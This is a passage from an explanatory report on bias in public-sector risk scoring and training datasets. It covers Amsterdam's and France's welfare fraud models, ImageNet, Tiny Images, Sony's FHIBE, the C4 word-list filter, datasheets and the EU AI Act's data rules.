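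Rejecting the model, as the council wanted, does nothing for people whom caseworkers wrongly suspect, because the city will check applications with or without an algorithm. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member of the council, accepts that the old process was discriminatory and says the council had always said so. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with low benefits, excessive paperwork and officials' distrust of claimants. De Zwart suggested using an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Such a system could still be biased, but its mistakes would mostly lead to unnecessary letters or missed offers of help, which are less harmful than an unannounced visit from an investigator.

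A better appeals process might not overcome claimants' opposition. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study of people's views on AI in welfare decisions. A hypothetical right of appeal raised trust only slightly and did not change benefit recipients' basic opposition. The researchers recommend involving vulnerable groups in developing such systems. Amsterdam involved them, and its experience suggests that consulting people will not earn their trust if they can't stop a project. Some claimants also want more openness about human officials. Kersing (2026) quotes one, Ceylan, who wants the municipality to show people every file, note and notification it holds about them.

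### Suspicion scores in France

Amsterdam's pilot covered about 1,600 applications. The French family benefits agency, CNAF, calculates more than 13 million risk scores a month from the data of over 32 million people, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026). La Quadrature, a digital rights group that is suing to have the system banned, reports that a low income, unemployment, and receiving the minimum income or disability benefits each raise a person's score.

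The agency may have a statistical reason for this, since people whose benefits depend on changing incomes have more to report and so more chances to make a mistake. If so, even an accurate model would still direct most investigations at poor and disabled people, many of whom had done nothing wrong.

CNAF confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias. La Quadrature du Net (2026) told the court that CNAF's statistics department has since studied both the 2018 model and its January 2026 replacement, and the group says the department acknowledged discriminatory effects in that study. CNAF's ethics committee discussed discriminatory bias in the new model in November 2025, before it came into use. According to the committee's minutes (CNAF, 2025), the Council of Europe has urged governments since 2017 to abandon such targeting, which would mean choosing people at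 random or at least justifying the targeting very rigorously.

Random checks would spread the burden evenly and give an agency results from a representative sample of claimants, but they would also waste more of people's time. If 3% of claims were fraudulent, as the Amsterdam council estimated for applications there, investigators would have to check about 33 people to find each fraudulent claim.

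Replacing machine learning with simple rules would not guarantee fairness either. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) examines a rule-based profile that the Dutch student finance agency used from 2012 to 2023 to choose whose grants to check. The profile contributed to indirect discrimination. The paper also presents a way to look for bias when an agency has no data on ethnicity or other protected characteristics. Software looks for groups of similar people whom the system treats unusually, and experts can then consider who those people are.

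Fifteen organisations brought the case against CNAF in October 2024, and the coalition has since grown to 25. France's official rights ombudsman gave the court an opinion in October 2025 that, according to La Quadrature du Net, confirmed the discrimination. CNAF published the source code of its current model in January 2026, after previously refusing to release the code of a model in use. The coalition wants the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to refer the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose interpretation of the law would bind courts in every member state.

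## Changing how data is collected and curated

Amsterdam tried to correct biased records by giving some past cases more weight than others. Developers can also change the data itself by removing material that should not be there or collecting better examples. The results are easiest to follow in public collections of photographs and web text, which outsiders can inspect.

### How ImageNet's people got their labels

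Most researchers use a subset of ImageNet with 1.2 million pictures. The full collection has 14 million, sorted into 21,841 categories. The subset has only three categories of people (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player), while the full collection had 2,832.

*Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) describes how ImageNet's creators built the dataset in 2009. They took nouns from WordNet, a database of English words begun at Princeton in 1985, and entered each one into image search engines. Only about 10% of the results matched the noun, so the creators paid more than 50,000 online workers to look through 160 million candidate pictures and select the matches.

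Every step in building ImageNet introduced errors. WordNet contained slurs, and the creators removed only the words that its definitions marked as offensive. Search engines tended to return the most distinctive pictures, so the "Bahamian" category mostly showed people in traditional costumes that Bahamians wear only on special occasions. Workers also tend to say yes when asked whether a picture shows a particular thing, so ImageNet included photographs of people labelled "debtors" and "snobs", although neither trait is visible in a photograph.

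### What the reviewers removed

Yang's team, which included two of ImageNet's creators, began reviewing the people categories in 2018. Twelve graduate students flagged a category as unsafe if it was insulting, or if it could cause offence when applied to a stranger. Online workers then rated how easily they could picture each remaining category, on a scale from 1 to 5. The team recommended against training models on categories that scored below 4.

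| Result of the review | Categories | Images | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 1,593 | 600,040 | slurs, "orphan", "Zen Buddhist" |
| Safe but hard to picture | 1,081 | 443,547 | "hobbyist", "job candidate" |
| Kept | 158 | 133,697 | "skier", "cashier" |

The rating was a rough test. "Sister" scored 4.6, perhaps because workers who had a sister could easily picture her, but a photograph of a stranger doesn't show whether she is anyone's sister. In March 2021 the team put the reduced collection online, along with a version of the smaller set with people's faces blurred, according to ImageNet (2021).

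Tiny Images, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) collection of about 80 million pictures, also took its labels from WordNet. Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large image datasets*, reported that its categories included racist and misogynistic slurs. MIT withdrew the whole collection in summer 2020 and asked researchers to delete their copies. In a statement quoted by The Next Web (2020), its creators said that the collection was too large, and the pictures too small at 32 by 32 pixels, for people to check reliably. Checking every picture for one second would take one person working full time about 11 years.

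Prabhu and Birhane also found that nobody had asked the people in ImageNet's pictures for permission, a problem that better labels could not solve. Some were women whom strangers had photographed on beaches or up their skirts. The researchers could easily identify some of these women using a commercial face-search website.

### Old copies stay in use

Correcting a dataset does not correct the copies people have already downloaded. *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* (Luccioni and Crawford, 2024) examined 65 models in a popular software library, all trained on some version of the full ImageNet collection. Only one had used the cleaned version, although 20 of the models were trained after its release. Another 24 had used the old version, which the official website no longer offered, and most of the rest had used companies' own copies.

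The cleaned version still contained 25,593 images from the deleted categories, because many images had more than one label. Some "cover girl" images, for example, remained under "G-string". Its "rapper" category contained only Black men.

It is hard to say how much these labels have hurt people who encounter a finished product, though the wrong to the people in the photographs is better documented. Developers often use ImageNet to teach a model general visual skills and then retrain it for another task, so a model that learned from a slur will not necessarily produce it. Luccioni and Crawford add that nobody can tell how many commercial systems used ImageNet.

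### Photographs taken with permission

Sony AI, Sony's research arm, spent about three years building a collection that avoids these problems. It released the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) in November 2025 with an article in *Nature*. FHIBE contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025, *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*). The participants came from more than 80 countries and areas.

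Each participant signed a consent form, and Sony's contractors had to pay at least the local minimum wage. The invitation warned that someone might misuse the pictures, for instance to make deepfakes. Participants can withdraw at any time, after which Sony replaces their pictures and tells users to delete the old version. Participants reported their own age, ancestry, pronouns and skin tone, so nobody had to guess these from a photograph. Sony also recorded the lighting, weather and camera, which can help a tester work out why a model fails.

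Participants had to be adults, pass a short English test, and live outside mainland China, countries under US sanctions, and four American states (California, Illinois, Texas and Washington). Hutiri and Hoag give no reason for excluding the states, but Illinois, Texas and Washington have laws specifically about biometric data. Older people and people with lighter skin were underrepresented.

FHIBE revealed previously undocumented faults. Biometric Update's *Sony AI releases benchmark testing database for computer vision fairness testing* reports that models performed worse on older people, and that some that handle both pictures and text associated long hair with "she" and short hair with "he". Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* (2025) reports that others linked African ancestry with rural settings or produced toxic language in response to certain prompts about gender.

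Collecting the pictures cost about $308,500, or $30 each. Quality checks, legal services and the data platform cost another $450,000, and neither figure includes the work of 25 Sony staff. At $30 a picture, a collection as large as the commonly used part of ImageNet would cost about $36 million.

FHIBE is too small for some of the comparisons its designers intended. They planned for 50 groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry, or about 40 people per group, which is few enough for chance alone to produce sizeable gaps between groups.

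Developers may use FHIBE to test models but not to train them, except to build tools that detect or reduce bias. A developer who finds a gap with FHIBE therefore needs other photographs to close it. Alice Xiang, who leads the project, said Sony did not want anyone to use the demographic labels to train race or gender classifiers (AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025)). The terms also forbid using FHIBE to evaluate law enforcement tools and some high-risk systems in work, education and immigration. These limits keep participants' images from being used to improve systems they might object to, but they also bar anyone from using FHIBE to check the kind of police software that led to Alvi Choudhury's arrest.

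### A word list that removed people's writing

Cleaning a dataset can introduce bias. The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, is a collection of English web pages used to train language models. Its creators deleted every page containing any word on a list of "bad" words originally compiled to keep those words out of a search engine's suggestions.

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared C4 with a version made without the list to see which pages it had removed, and used software to sort the pages by dialect. The list had removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in what the researchers call Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. One reason is that the list applied regardless of who was speaking, and it included a reclaimed slur that is less offensive when Black speakers use it among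 themselves.

Many of the deleted pages were harmless. When the researchers grouped a sample of 100,000 by subject, only 31% were in largely sexual groups. Other groups covered science, medicine, law and politics. Of the identity terms they checked, those for sexual orientation were the most likely to appear on deleted pages. In a small sample of those pages, 22% of the ones mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" contained nothing offensive or sexual. Most of the pages in that sample did contain such material, but the list also deleted discussions of subjects such as same-sex marriage.

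The list also removed long documents more often than short ones. It removed about 8% of C4's pages but 21% of its text. If one word in 10,000 is on such a list, a 400-word page has about a 4% chance of containing a listed word, while a 4,000-word page has a 33% chance.

Dropping the list would not have made C4 representative, however. African American English made up 0.07% of the finished collection, and the researchers' figures imply a share of only about 0.11% without the list. Most of the shortage must have had other causes, such as C4's other filters or the web itself. The software used to identify the dialect may also have missed some of it, because it was trained on tweets. Dodge and colleagues expect models trained on such data to work less well for the people whose writing is missing, but they did not train models to test this.

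Researchers have recommended that developers stop removing pages just because they contain a word on a list. Some later collections filter whole websites instead. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a first filter that checks only web addresses, using a list of 4.6 million blocked domains and a score for suspicious words in the address. This filter can keep a medical page that contains an obscene word, but one mistaken entry in the list can remove an entire site.

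*Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a filter that made many such mistakes. It blocked any site where even a small share of pages contained banned expressions, and the paper acknowledges that many of the blocked sites were harmless. The developers preferred losing those sites to training a model that behaved harmfully. That priority is reasonable, since abusive text can also hurt minorities, but developers need a count like Dodge's to know whose writing they are excluding.

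### Datasheets for datasets

A datasheet is a set of standard questions that a dataset's makers answer and publish with the data. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the idea in 2018. FHIBE's datasheet covers why Sony made the dataset, what it contains, how Sony gathered and processed it, what people may use it for, and who distributes and maintains it. Sony also reports there that older people are underrepresented, which developers need to know before they trust a test result.

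People who build datasets from web pages often cannot answer such questions, because they don't know who wrote the pages. Dodge and colleagues suggest that dataset builders report which sites the text came from, what it contains and what the filters removed.

Yalta and Yalta (2026) point out in *Smart Data Portfolios* that datasheets make individual datasets easier to understand but do not settle how an institution should choose and combine them. ImageNet's history also gives some reason to doubt that publishing a dataset's faults will change what developers do. Yang's team publicly identified the unsafe categories in 2019, and developers went on training models with them. In the hospital case, the manufacturer said openly that its score predicted cost, and hospitals still used it to decide who needed care.

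Neither case tested datasheets, so this evidence is indirect. It suggests that a datasheet helps mainly when someone with the power to reject the data reads it.

### The costs of being included

Adding more people from a neglected group to a dataset can make a system work better for them, but it can also expose them to new harm. In January 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a collection of about a million photographs from Flickr, to help make face recognition fairer. The photographers had published them under Creative Commons licences, which allow others to reuse them. Prabhu and Birhane explain that such a licence deals with copyright and does not mean that the person in the picture has consented. The collection has since been taken down.

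Paying people for their data does not always make collecting it ethical. In October 2019 the *New York Daily News* reported that a Google contractor had sent teams to collect face scans in exchange for $5 gift cards. Google wanted its phones' face unlock to work on darker skin. Workers said managers had told them to approach homeless people in Atlanta and to hide that they were recording faces. Google suspended the project. Its aim was reasonable, but people who badly need $5 are poorly placed to refuse, and they cannot give informed consent to a recording they don't know about.

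Checking for bias creates a similar difficulty, because it requires data on the groups a system might harm. Disabled job applicants, for example, may fear that an employer that asks about disability will use the answer against them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of data on ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation especially tightly. It restricts data on sex, age and nationality less, so an institution can test for bias by nationality more easily than by ethnicity.

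### Is bias a data problem?

Xiang argues that developers have to start with the data, because later adjustments can reduce some bias but cannot supply missing consent or fully make up for poor examples. The strongest support comes from cases where researchers changed only the data. Training on a few hundred new photographs closed a skin-cancer model's performance gap between light and dark skin, and giving the hospital score a new label removed most of its measured bias. Yang and colleagues add that even most technical methods for making a model fairer need demographic data.

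The computer scientist Sara Hooker replied to this view in a 2021 essay, *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"*. She argued that developers' choices about a model also determine whom it fails, and that nobody can remove every bias from a large dataset in advance. For example, she noted that compressing a model can make it much worse for a small group while its average accuracy barely changes.

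The chest X-ray research supports Hooker's argument, because a different training method could close gaps between age groups without new images. But the resulting fairness often did not carry over to other hospitals, so the method did not remove the need for local data.

Other critics think that both sides overlook what a system is for and who controls it. The Art Newspaper (2019) reported that when the ImageNet team announced its removals, the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen welcomed them but doubted that "technical de-biasing" would resolve the deeper issues. Luccioni and Crawford later argued that assigning an identity to a stranger from a photograph is itself an exercise of power, an objection that more balanced data would not address. They cite the surviving category "sleeper", which includes people photographed asleep on trains without their knowledge.

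Hooker and Xiang disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest, since Xiang accepts that later repairs help and Hooker does not deny that data matters. The best repair depends on the fault, and researchers can often find it by experiment. But measuring error cannot settle the argument about power. Amsterdam's Participation Council, for example, objected to how much personal data the fraud model used, and fairer results would not have reduced that amount.

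### What European law will require

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets rules for the data that developers use to build "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess eligibility for public benefits. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose. It must also suit the place and setting where people will use the system. Developers have to check the data for biases that could lead to discrimination or harm people's health, safety or rights, and take suitable steps to prevent or reduce those biases.

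The article also covers faults that more data would not fix. Developers must state their assumptions about what the data is supposed to measure, which could call a label like medical cost into question. But the article sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently representative", so much will depend on how regulators and courts interpret it.

The Act makes an exception to the limits on sensitive data so that developers can look for bias. A 2026 amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved this exception to a new Article 4a and widened it. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that it now covers other AI systems as well as high-risk ones, and organisations that use AI as well as those that develop it. For high-risk systems, a developer may process sensitive data only when strictly necessary to find and correct bias, and when synthetic or anonymised data would not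 work. The developer must also limit reuse of the data, keep it secure and delete it after correcting the bias.

The deletion rule protects people's privacy but could make later checks harder. Amsterdam's model looked fair by nationality in tests, then became biased in the opposite direction in the live pilot. A developer that had deleted its ethnicity data after a successful test would have to collect it again to detect such a reversal.

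The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 10. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that they will apply to stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring and welfare, from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Until then, people in the EU who are rejected or flagged by a biased system must rely on older laws, mainly discrimination and data protection law.
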